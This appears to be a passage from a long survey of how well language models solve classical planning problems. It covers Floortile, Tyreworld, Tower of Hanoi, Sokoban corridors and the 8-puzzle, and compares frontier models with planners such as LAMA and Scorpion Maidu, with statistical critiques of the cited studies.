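The test comes from Rivera Petit's 2023 master's thesis at the University of Basel, *Computational Complexity of Classical Planning Domains Based on Grids*. Rivera Petit proved that a Floortile problem that starts with an unpainted grid is solvable exactly when every column contains at least one tile that the goal leaves unpainted and the grid has at least as many such tiles as robots.

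The conditions are necessary because robots can't step onto paint. A robot painting the last tile in a column stands on the tile directly above or below it. That tile is unpainted, and it stays unpainted because nothing else in the column is painted afterward. So each column needs at least one unpainted tile. Each robot also ends on an unpainted tile, so there must be at least as many unpainted tiles as robots.

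The proof that the conditions are sufficient gives a method. In a column with one robot, the robot goes to the bottom and moves upwards, painting each tile after leaving it, until it reaches the lowest free tile. It then goes to the top and works down in the same way. With several columns, the robots finish one column before starting the next.

Competition problems leave an entire row free, so they meet the first condition, and they meet the second as long as there are no more robots than columns. The solution is to paint the row farthest from the free row first, then work back towards the free row.

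A small problem of the same kind shows that this works. The grid has three columns and four rows, numbered 0 to 3 from top to bottom. Row 0 stays unpainted, and the goal is to paint the other rows as a black and white chequerboard with white corners. Robot 1 starts in row 2, column 1, and robot 2 in row 0, column 3. Both have white paint.

| Steps | Actions | Robot's position when painting | Tile painted |
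|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paint | row 2, column 1 | row 3, column 1, white |
| 2–4 | right, change colour, paint | row 2, column 2 | row 3, column 2, black |
| 5–7 | right, change colour, paint | row 2, column 3 | row 3, column 3, white |
| 8–10 | up, change colour, paint | row 1, column 3 | row 2, column 3, black |
| 11–13 | left, change colour, paint | row 1, column 2 | row 2, column 2, white |
| 14–16 | left, change colour, paint | row 1, column 1 | row 2, column 1, black |
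| 17–19 | up, change colour, paint | row 0, column 1 | row 1, column 1, white |
| 20–22 | right, change colour, paint | row 0, column 2 | row 1, column 2, black |
| 23 | robot 2 paints | row 0, column 3 | row 1, column 3, white |

Every painting action is legal because the tile is directly below the robot, unpainted and unoccupied. The moves are legal too. Steps 2 and 5 take robot 1 along row 2 before any tile there is painted. Step 8 takes it up to row 1, and steps 11 and 14 take it along that row, which is still unpainted. Steps 17 and 20 are in row 0, where only the third tile is occupied, by robot 2. After step 23 all nine tiles have the right colour.

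The order of the rows is essential. If the robots had stayed in row 0 and painted row 1 first, they could never have reached rows 2 and 3, and the problem would have become unsolvable. A model that tries a few such openings, all of which fail, could wrongly conclude that the goal is impossible.

The plan is valid but not cost-optimal. It changes colour seven times. If robot 1 instead painted all the tiles of one colour in a row before changing, it would need only three colour changes and four more sideways steps. That plan would also have 23 actions, but its total cost would be 16 lower under the usual action costs, where a colour change has the highest cost.

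o1-preview had made the same kind of mistake on PlanBench's Blocksworld problems with random names. Floortile does contain real dead ends, unlike Blocksworld, so a verdict of "impossible" is harder to dismiss at a glance. But the test requires only counting free tiles.

### Tyreworld with random symbols

To test how well o1-preview generalizes, Wang and colleagues replaced the words in the Tyreworld problems with random symbols. Its success rate fell from 100% to 20%.

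Each version had ten problems, so the number solved fell from ten to two. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. The size of the fall is much less certain, because solving two out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. That range includes the 37.3% that o1-preview reached on Blocksworld with random strings, so the experiments don't show that renaming hurts performance more in Tyreworld than in Blocksworld.

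There are reasons to expect that it would, though. Blocksworld has four actions and Tyreworld thirteen. With ordinary words, a model can order the steps using what it knows about cars. With symbols, it has to work out the whole order from the preconditions alone. The 100% therefore probably reflects knowledge of tyre changing as well as planning. But the model still solved two of the ten problems with symbols, and a 19-step plan made of meaningless symbols can't come from knowledge of cars unless the model first recognises the domain from its rules.

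### Does spatial complexity explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by spatial complexity. They say o1-preview follows constraints well and checks its own work, but has trouble making decisions and managing memory, particularly in tasks that need robust spatial reasoning. They also say it generalises to new problems only where the spatial relations are simple. Liu and colleagues similarly concluded in 2023 that domains with complex spatial relationships were the hardest for GPT-4.

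Floortile and Termes fit this account, since both take place on a grid and their rules depend on which tiles are neighbours. Barman has no grid or distances, and the robot never moves. The model has to track what each hand holds and what is in each glass. o1-preview still scored 0% there, as GPT-4 had, so the account covers only two of the three failures and is at best incomplete.

The account also has trouble with domains that are spatial but where o1-preview did well. On PlanBench it solved nearly all the Logistics problems. A later study with two of the same researchers, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, classes Logistics as a spatial domain along with Floortile and Termes, and Barman as a sequential one. (Jianzhu Yao, its first author, is not the Yao who led the work on tree of thoughts.)

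That study tested spatial tracking separately. The researchers adapted Floortile by giving a model a starting position and a list of moves up, down, left and right, and asking for the robot's final position. Across 90 such problems, GPT-4o and o1-mini became less accurate as the lists grew longer, while the full version of o1 made no mistakes on lists of up to 29 moves. In another test, the models received a complete sequence of actions and states and had to report the state at a given step. The full o1 was again the most consistent. If o1-preview resembled the full o1, its failures in Floortile did not come from losing track of the robot's position or from a general inability to look up earlier states, which is one interpretation of the memory problem.

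Yao and colleagues also gave the models 1,280 planning problems from 21 domains, written in PDDL, and checked the plans with VAL. The domains include Barman, Floortile, Termes and Blocksworld, and several have numerical goals, such as earning at least $100 by trading. The table shows the percentage of problems with each outcome. The last column is the average number of steps that the solved problems required, calculated from a score that weights each solved problem by its length.

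| Model | Valid plan | Rule broken | Goal not reached | Other error | Average steps in solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 58.6 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 5.6 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 48.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6 | 28.6 | 44.8 | 6.1 | 22 |
| o1-mini | 13.2 | 68.9 | 5.9 | 12.0 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 81.6 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 7 |

These figures support the claim that o1 follows rules better than ordinary models. About nine in ten of GPT-4o's failures were broken rules, compared with fewer than half of o1's. The figures also show that o1's problems were not all short. But DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, broke rules in almost half of the problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, did so less often than R1 or o1-mini. Claude usually followed the rules but failed to reach the goal. Following the rules and reaching the goal therefore seem to be partly separate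 abilities, and training that improves one may not improve the other as much.

The same study suggests another explanation for the zeros. Across ten domains, o1's accuracy fell as the number of possible combinations of state and action grew, and depended less on the number of legal actions at each step. This could account for Barman as well as the grid domains. With three ingredients, three cocktails and four glasses, each glass can be empty or contain one of six drinks. That gives 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations, compared with 501 arrangements of five blocks, even before counting the hands, the shaker or which glasses are dirty.

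Size can't be the whole explanation either. Ten domains are a small sample for a correlation, and they differ in much besides size. The table trick works in Blocksworld no matter how many arrangements there are, and the ten-step cocktail recipe works for any number of glasses. Plan length alone doesn't separate the domains either, since the recipes above take 41 actions for three new wheels in Tyreworld and 38 for three cocktails in Barman.

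One difference that fits the results in all six domains is how far everyday knowledge leads to a legal plan. Tyreworld, Blocksworld and Grippers work much like changing a tyre, stacking blocks and carrying balls in real life. Barman, Floortile and Termes have rules that a person would not guess. The bartender may not hold a glass while shaking, the robot can't walk on paint, and the builder needs temporary stairs. The worse results on Tyreworld with random symbols are also consistent with this explanation. However, it was proposed after the results were known, and six domains are too few to test it properly. A better experiment would change one feature at a time, for example by removing the free-hand rule from Barman.

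### How much ten problems can show

The first table gives 95% ranges for true success rates, assuming the problems are independent. A model with a true success rate of *p* fails all ten problems with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. At *p* = 0.31 this is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% range, so a model that solves almost a third of all Barman problems could score 0 out of 10. By the same calculation, a model with a true success rate of 69% could score 10 out of 10.

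The best-supported result is that o1-preview was much better at Blocksworld and Tyreworld than at Barman, Floortile and Termes, at least on problems like these. The ranges for its success rate, 69–100% in the first two domains and 0–31% in the other three, don't overlap. If its success rate is the same in those three domains, 0 out of 30 puts that rate below about 12%.

A gap of one or two problems between two models in a single domain could easily be luck, so the study can't reliably rank GPT-4 and o1-mini where their scores are close. It also can't show whether the difference between 90% in Grippers and 100% in Blocksworld is more than chance.

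The paper also reports more than ten GPT-4 errors in Grippers, though it lists only ten problems. If one plan can be counted under several kinds of error, the total is possible, but the counts don't show how many plans failed for each reason. If each plan is counted only once, either the number of problems or the error counts are wrong.

The conclusion also praises o1-preview's performance on Barman, where the model solved no problems. Its plans may have broken fewer rules than GPT-4's, but a single illegal action makes a plan fail. The success rates are therefore better evidence of planning ability than the paper's verdicts on individual domains, and they give no reason to think that o1-preview could plan in Barman.

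## 2025: whether reasoning models fail beyond a certain problem size

In 2024, o1-preview solved nearly all small Blocksworld problems but only about a quarter of those with longer plans. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which concluded that every reasoning model they tested stops working beyond some problem size. They called this effect a "complete accuracy collapse". The paper drew wide press coverage and several rebuttals, which found some real mistakes in it.

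### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The Apple team used four puzzles whose size an experimenter can set:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red checkers and *n* blue ones face each other in a row with one empty square between them, and the two colours must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour. It can't move backward.
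- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver combines two stacks of blocks into one stack in a given order.

All four are classical planning problems, though the team described them in English instead of PDDL. A simulator checked each answer move by move, as VAL does, and accepted valid solutions of any length.

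The main comparison tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model from which DeepSeek trained R1. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's output. It analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer for the models in the main comparison.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest, every model scored zero or close to it, even when the ordinary models got enough extra attempts to match the reasoning models' token use.

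The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter around the size where accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly far below their token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how reasoning scales. Training could also have taught the models to stop early on problems they are unlikely to solve. Forcing them to continue would help separate the two explanations, but the study did not test this.

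### Why a larger puzzle isn't always a harder one

To move *n* disks in the Tower of Hanoi, one has to move the top *n* − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the other *n* − 1 back on top of it. If *L*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

*L*(*n*) = 2*L*(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives *L*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves with eight disks and 1,023 with ten, but solving it requires almost no search. A solver can move the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move, always in the same direction around the pegs. On every even-numbered move, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

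Checker Jumping has shorter solutions, but a wrong move can leave the row stuck. Every solution takes *n*² + 2*n* moves, or (*n* + 1)² − 1. Each red checker must pass each blue one, which takes *n*² jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2*n* slides.

Apple's version of Blocks World, unlike the usual one, has room for only three stacks, so the method of first putting every block on the table doesn't work. For the arrangements the team used, with an even number of blocks *n*, a different method solves the puzzle in 2*n* − 1 moves. With four blocks, for example, A and B start in one stack and C and D in another, with B and D on top. The goal is a single stack in the place where A and B began, with D at the bottom, then B, C and A. The solver moves B onto D, A to the empty place and B onto A. It then moves D, B, C and A, in that order, to their final positions, for a total of seven moves.

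The table shows how many moves the puzzles required at the sizes where Shojaee and colleagues report a collapse. The sizes for the Tower of Hanoi and Blocks World are those reported for DeepSeek-R1.

| Puzzle | Size at collapse | Moves in a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 9 disks | 511 |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks | 59 by the recipe above |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
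| River Crossing | 3 pairs, boat for 2 | 11 |

Plan length doesn't predict failure across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing problems are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. For this reason, they compare sizes only within a puzzle.

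### How small errors add up

Within one puzzle, small errors compound as the solution gets longer. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently and without corrections, it gets the first two right with probability *p* × *p* and all *L* moves right with probability

*P* = *p*ᴸ.

If *p* is 0.999 and *L* is 1,000, then *P* is about 0.37. A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves would therefore fail almost two-thirds of 1,000-move problems. The table shows the formula's results for the Tower of Hanoi.

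| Disks | Moves | Solved if *p* = 0.99 | Solved if *p* = 0.999 | Solved if *p* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each additional disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so if a model's error rate per move stays constant, each disk roughly squares its success rate. A model that solves 90% of problems at one size would solve 81% with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. A constant error rate per move therefore looks like a collapse on a graph of success rate against number of disks.

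The formula explains why a sudden drop doesn't by itself show that a model has stopped reasoning, but it doesn't fit Apple's results well. With ten disks, Claude typically made its first mistake around move 100. At an error rate of one in 100 moves, it would have solved only 73% of five-disk problems, but it solved nearly all of them. With 12 disks, it sometimes failed before move 50, earlier than with ten, whereas a constant error rate would put the first mistake in about the same place for both sizes. Claude's error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

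Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that this formula fits poorly. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model selects the relevant parts of earlier text, build up over a long task until the model writes a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable parameters. With one of them set to 2, it becomes

*P* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

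where *c* is the length of the task and *r* is a noise rate. This curve stays flat for longer and then drops faster. If both formulas give 90% at 100 moves, *p*ᴸ gives 95% at 50 moves and 66% at 400, while theirs gives over 99.9% and 13%.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the attention explanation on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the Tower of Hanoi task, the models had to give the first *c* moves for ten disks. The disks were numbered in random order so that the models could not recite a memorised solution, and the models were told exactly which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still fell steeply as *c* grew, and the curve fitted the decline well. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the decline to accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. However, a curve with two free parameters can fit many gradual declines, so the good fit is stronger evidence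 for the shape of the decline than for the attention explanation.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable token. DeepSeek-R1 did no better. With eight disks it solved none of the problems, compared with 18.2% with sampling. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate because the most probable token can also be wrong.

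### Output limits

The best-known reply is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is that the models didn't have enough tokens to write out the answers. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so the full list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the 64,000-token limit. Lawsen also cites a replication in which a model stopped partway "to avoid making this too long".

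Shojaee and colleagues then removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. The objection is weak for smaller puzzles, because the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes at most about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge their own limits. But that doesn't explain mistakes early in the list, and with eight disks the first one typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

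Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. No answer came near the output limit, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. The output limit therefore can't explain the collapse, at least for this model. Accumulated errors could still explain it, since the model had to get all 255 moves right across the requests.

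### River Crossing problems with no solution

Lawsen also found that some of the River Crossing problems were impossible, because no plan can bring six or more pairs across in a boat for three people. The original paper counted every answer to these problems as a failure, including correct statements that no solution exists.

This objection is right, and Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger numbers change the structure of the puzzle, but do not say that the removed problems had no solution. They argue that their finding stands because most models already fail with three pairs.

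That is true of the models they tested, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two. It also solved problems with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which a simple method solves in 197 crossings. One pair stays with the boat, takes another pair across, and returns for the next. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no step can break the rule.

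The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where this method fails because the boat can't hold two pairs. These puzzles have far shorter solutions but few legal sequences of crossings. In River Crossing at least, the amount of search required seems to affect the model's success more than the number of moves does.

### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The full list of 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens, while the programs took fewer than 5,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote such programs with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen says there were too few trials for a reliable figure.

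Many programming textbooks include a recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi, so writing one mainly shows that a model knows the method. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning without tools, much as a mathematics exam may ask students to integrate by hand. That aim is reasonable, but it makes their result less relevant to anyone who just needs a valid plan. Tools make a large difference in other tasks too. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models answered 1% of the deepest problems correctly without tools and 88% when they could run code.

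Apple's own results suggest that the models' problem was carrying out the method. When Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, the models collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The team reports the same for Checker Jumping and concludes that models have trouble following given steps. But the Checker Jumping algorithm is a search procedure that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following it still has to do the whole search to find the right moves, so only the Tower of Hanoi result supports the team's conclusion.

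*LEAD* (2026) describes a better test for both puzzles. Its prompts give the optimal strategy, and the model must write the state after each move, so researchers can tell whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the state.

### Sokoban corridors

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) removed almost all the search from a planning problem and varied only its length. They reduced the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban to a straight corridor with the worker at one end, the goal at the other and one box between them. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal.

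The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, in steps of five, and each came in four orientations, making 80 maps. Monti and colleagues gave each map eight times to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The prompt contained one solved example, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct sequence exactly. Accuracy fell steadily once a solution took more than about 25 to 30 moves, and the models almost always failed on long corridors.

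Monti and colleagues' own analysis points to counting errors as the cause of the decline in success on longer corridors, although they suggest that it may reflect a basic limit on planning ahead. A corridor appears in the prompt as a long row of identical characters, and the model must count them and write the same move the right number of times. If it has a small chance of miscounting at each square, its success rate falls exponentially with length, as *p*ᴸ, where *p* is the chance of counting a square correctly and *L* is the corridor's length. GPT-5-mini departed from this pattern with an unexplained peak at a length of about 50.

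A second experiment supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini had to describe each corridor as a PDDL problem file, and a classical planner then found the plan. This helped only modestly. Just 7 of the 320 runs had syntax errors, and in most of the other failures the planner correctly solved a corridor that didn't match the one in the prompt.

Monti and colleagues found that the models wrote more as the corridors grew, and on long ones they often repeated the same step until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. The shortening of reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues saw on hard problems is therefore not a general property of reasoning models near their limits.

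The threshold of 25 to 30 moves did not hold for other models either. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports results for corridors of 90 to 100 squares, where GPT-5-mini had solved about 13%.

| Model | Without a planner | With a planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | about 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 68% |

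Gemini 2.5 Flash came out before GPT-5-mini, so newer models being better doesn't fully explain the difference. It did much worse with a planner, possibly because it described the corridors wrongly. The scores are also less certain than a validator's, because GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and a model that miscounts long corridors may misjudge long plans. Even so, some models from 2025 apparently handled corridors three times as long as the supposed limit, and by 2026 the best models wrote valid plans of several hundred steps in much harder domains.

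### The 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle has short solutions, but finding them requires search. Eight numbered tiles and one empty space fill a 3 × 3 grid, and the solver slides tiles into the space until they are in order. A simple program can search all 181,440 solvable arrangements, and none takes more than 31 moves to solve.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 of these puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B, without code or other tools. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% from the rules alone and 30%, the best result, when the prompt also showed worked examples of a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle with any prompt, and Llama solved none.

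Success didn't fall steadily with the length of the shortest solution. With the search examples, GPT-5-Thinking did as well on some groups of puzzles with medium-length solutions as on those with shorter ones. But each group had only ten puzzles, so small differences between groups mean little.

The models then had up to three more attempts at each puzzle they had failed, starting from the last legal position. When given a description of the error and the length of the shortest remaining solution, GPT-5-Thinking reached 68%. Its successful runs took 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens on average, and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 18%, the same as when it continued without feedback.

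In the last experiment, a program listed the legal moves, the model chose one, and the program updated the board and prompted the model again. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the attempt. GPT-5-mini usually reached the 50-move limit.

Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to track the board. But the set-up probably made planning harder. Each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model couldn't see its earlier plans or the other positions it had visited. A solver that always chose the first move of a shortest solution would never loop, but one that found a different, longer route each time easily could. The zero therefore shows that the models couldn't reliably find short solutions from scratch, but it doesn't show that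 they can't plan, since GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the same puzzles when it wrote whole solutions.

### Newer models on the original puzzles

*End-to-end PDDL Planning* also tests GPT-5-mini on Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld problems of increasing length, with instructions to find a shortest plan. On average, the model solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi problems without a planner and 91% with one. In Blocksworld, it did equally well with and without a planner on plans of two to eight actions, and the planner added about seven percentage points on plans of 10 to 12. These averages show that GPT-5-mini did well on a mix of sizes, but not at which size, if any, its success rate fell to zero.

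Stronger models still have trouble with large puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles. Three were from the Apple study, and the others included Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small problems but dropped quickly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the task.

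Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine reasoning would degrade gradually and that an abrupt drop is a sign of pattern matching. But they also use *p*ᴸ to explain why the Tower of Hanoi becomes so hard, and that formula gives an abrupt drop even for a model that follows the right method and rarely makes mistakes. Their collapse threshold, the size at which accuracy falls fastest, doesn't distinguish reasoning from pattern matching either, because any falling curve has such a point.

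If errors accumulate, checking each step should help more than making the model reason for longer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by splitting the work into single steps. A model that gets one step in 1,000 wrong would almost certainly fail if it answered each step only once. But if it answered each step five times, with independent errors, and a program took the majority answer, the error rate per step would fall to about one in 100 million, and the whole solution would be correct about 99% of the time.

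## Late 2025 and 2026: frontier models against competition-winning planners

The puzzle studies of 2025 left open whether large problems are especially hard for language models or hard for any solver. Running classical planners on the same problems helps to answer that. In mid-2025 the planners were still well ahead. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), 73% of the steps planned by o1 were executable, compared with 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 100% for the planner Fast Downward. Within a year, a language model had outperformed the planners on a much harder test.

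### Eight domains and 360 new instances

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (November 2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with the planner LAMA on eight domains from the 2023 competition's Learning Track, in which planners may first train on sample problems from each domain. They generated 45 instances per domain in the competition's range of sizes. The instances are new, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

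| Domain | Task | Size of the instances | LAMA's longest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 5–477 blocks | 1,194 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some without gluten | 4–284 children | 252 |
| Floortile | Paint a grid of tiles in a pattern | 12–899 tiles | 62 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors in a lift | 1–470 passengers | 1,438 |
| Rovers | Collect samples, take images and send data | 1–29 rovers | 1,194 |
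| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 1–78 boxes | 860 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 1–474 spanners | 21 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 3–49 vehicles | 212 |

Each prompt contained the two PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains, Gripper and Logistics. The models had one attempt per instance and no tools, so they couldn't write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per instance. LAMA normally keeps looking for better plans after finding one, but here it stopped at the first.

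In 2026, Corrêa and colleagues revised the study and retitled it *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They added newer and older language models, along with DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two planners from the 2023 competition. The table gives the results with the original names.

| Solver | Type | Solved, of 360 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | reasoning model | 245 | 68% |
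| Scorpion Maidu | planner | 234 | 65% |
| DecStar | planner | 227 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | reasoning model | 205 | 57% |
| LAMA | planner | 204 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning model | 157 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning model | 155 | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | ordinary model | 20 | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | ordinary model | 0 | 0% |

The 2025 version concluded that GPT-5 was on a par with LAMA, a planner whose current version dates from 2011. In the revision, GPT-5 compares less well with the two newer planners, solving 29 fewer instances than Scorpion Maidu. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 90 more instances than Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than any of the three planners.

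GPT-5 solved ten times as many instances as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. Reasoning training is probably the main cause of the improvement, although the two models also differ in other ways.

### Where the lead comes from

The totals do not show the large differences between domains. For each of the four solvers in the 2025 version, the table shows the number of instances solved out of 45 per domain.

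| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 23 | 27 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | 30 | 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 22 | 16 |

GPT-5 beat LAMA in only two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 50 more instances. It tied in Floortile and solved 49 fewer in the other five domains combined. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu has the same shape:

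| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|
| Childsnack | +21 |
| Spanner | +15 |
| Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport together | −1 |
| Miconic | −9 |
| Rovers | −15 |
| Total | +11 |

Scorpion Maidu would lead by 10 instances without Childsnack and by 4 without Spanner, while Gemini's lead would grow to 26 without Rovers. Another reasonable choice of eight domains could therefore have reversed the ranking. Each model had only one attempt per instance, so a second run would probably change the totals a little, but the gaps of 15 to 21 instances within a single domain are too large to be luck.

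Planners may do badly in Spanner because their usual heuristic assumes that actions never make a fact false. In this domain, the agent walks along a one-way path to a gate, picking up spanners on the way, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. The obvious strategy is to pick up every spanner. But under the heuristic's assumption, one spanner is enough for every nut, so the heuristic doesn't guide the planner to collect more before the agent reaches the gate and can't go back. LAMA's longest plan in this domain has 21 steps, so it solved only small instances, while GPT-5 solved all 45.

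Childsnack has a similar trap. Under the same assumption, one loaf is enough for all the sandwiches, and using gluten-free bread for a child without an allergy does no harm. A person would make the gluten-free sandwiches first. The loaves and sandwiches are also interchangeable, so a search has many more arrangements to consider.

Miconic can also be solved with a simple rule, fetching and delivering passengers one at a time. The planners' usual estimate works well there, and LAMA solved every instance. The models probably lost points through mistakes in very long plans. In general, models seem to win in domains where a simple rule works but the planners' general-purpose estimates are misleading.

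The planners are also weak in different domains. Adding up the best planner's score in each domain gives 253 solved instances, eight more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved. Running all three planners on every instance would solve at least that many, but could take up to 90 minutes per instance.

### Floortile

Floortile shows the models' progress most clearly. GPT-4 solved none of 20 problems in 2023, and o1-preview scored zero in 2024. In the 2025 comparison, DeepSeek-R1 solved 5 of 45 instances, Gemini 2.5 Pro 6 and GPT-5 10. The planner LAMA also solved 10, though it and GPT-5 each solved three instances that the other missed. In the 2026 revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 and the best planner 21.

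Floortile is difficult for planners for much the same reason as Spanner. A planner that ignores the facts an action makes false doesn't account for painted tiles blocking the way, so it can trap a robot among them. Each painted tile takes at least one action, and LAMA's longest plan had 62 steps, so it can't have painted more than 62 tiles in any instance. The largest grids have several hundred.

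The lead of four instances could be chance, but the rise from 6 to 25 instances between two Gemini versions is too large to be chance. Painting the row farthest from the free row first works on competition-style grids of any size, so a model that did this without mistakes would solve all 45 instances.

### What an answer costs

The 2025 experiment cost about $100 for GPT-5 and $9 for DeepSeek-R1. If these totals cover both the 360 original instances and the 360 renamed copies that Corrêa and colleagues tested, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per answer and R1 a little over one cent. GPT-5 always answered within 30 minutes and Gemini 2.5 Pro within ten, so both stayed within the planners' time limit.

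LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs an estimated 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues describe language models as orders of magnitude less efficient than planners.

The gap in cost is narrower on hard problems. If LAMA used its full half-hour on each of the 156 instances it failed, it would need 78 hours on one core. Cloud providers rent a core for a few cents an hour, so those failures would cost a few dollars, compared with about $50 for GPT-5 on all 360 instances. The planner's cost advantage is far larger on easy problems, which it solves in a fraction of a second.

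### Plan quality and optimal planning

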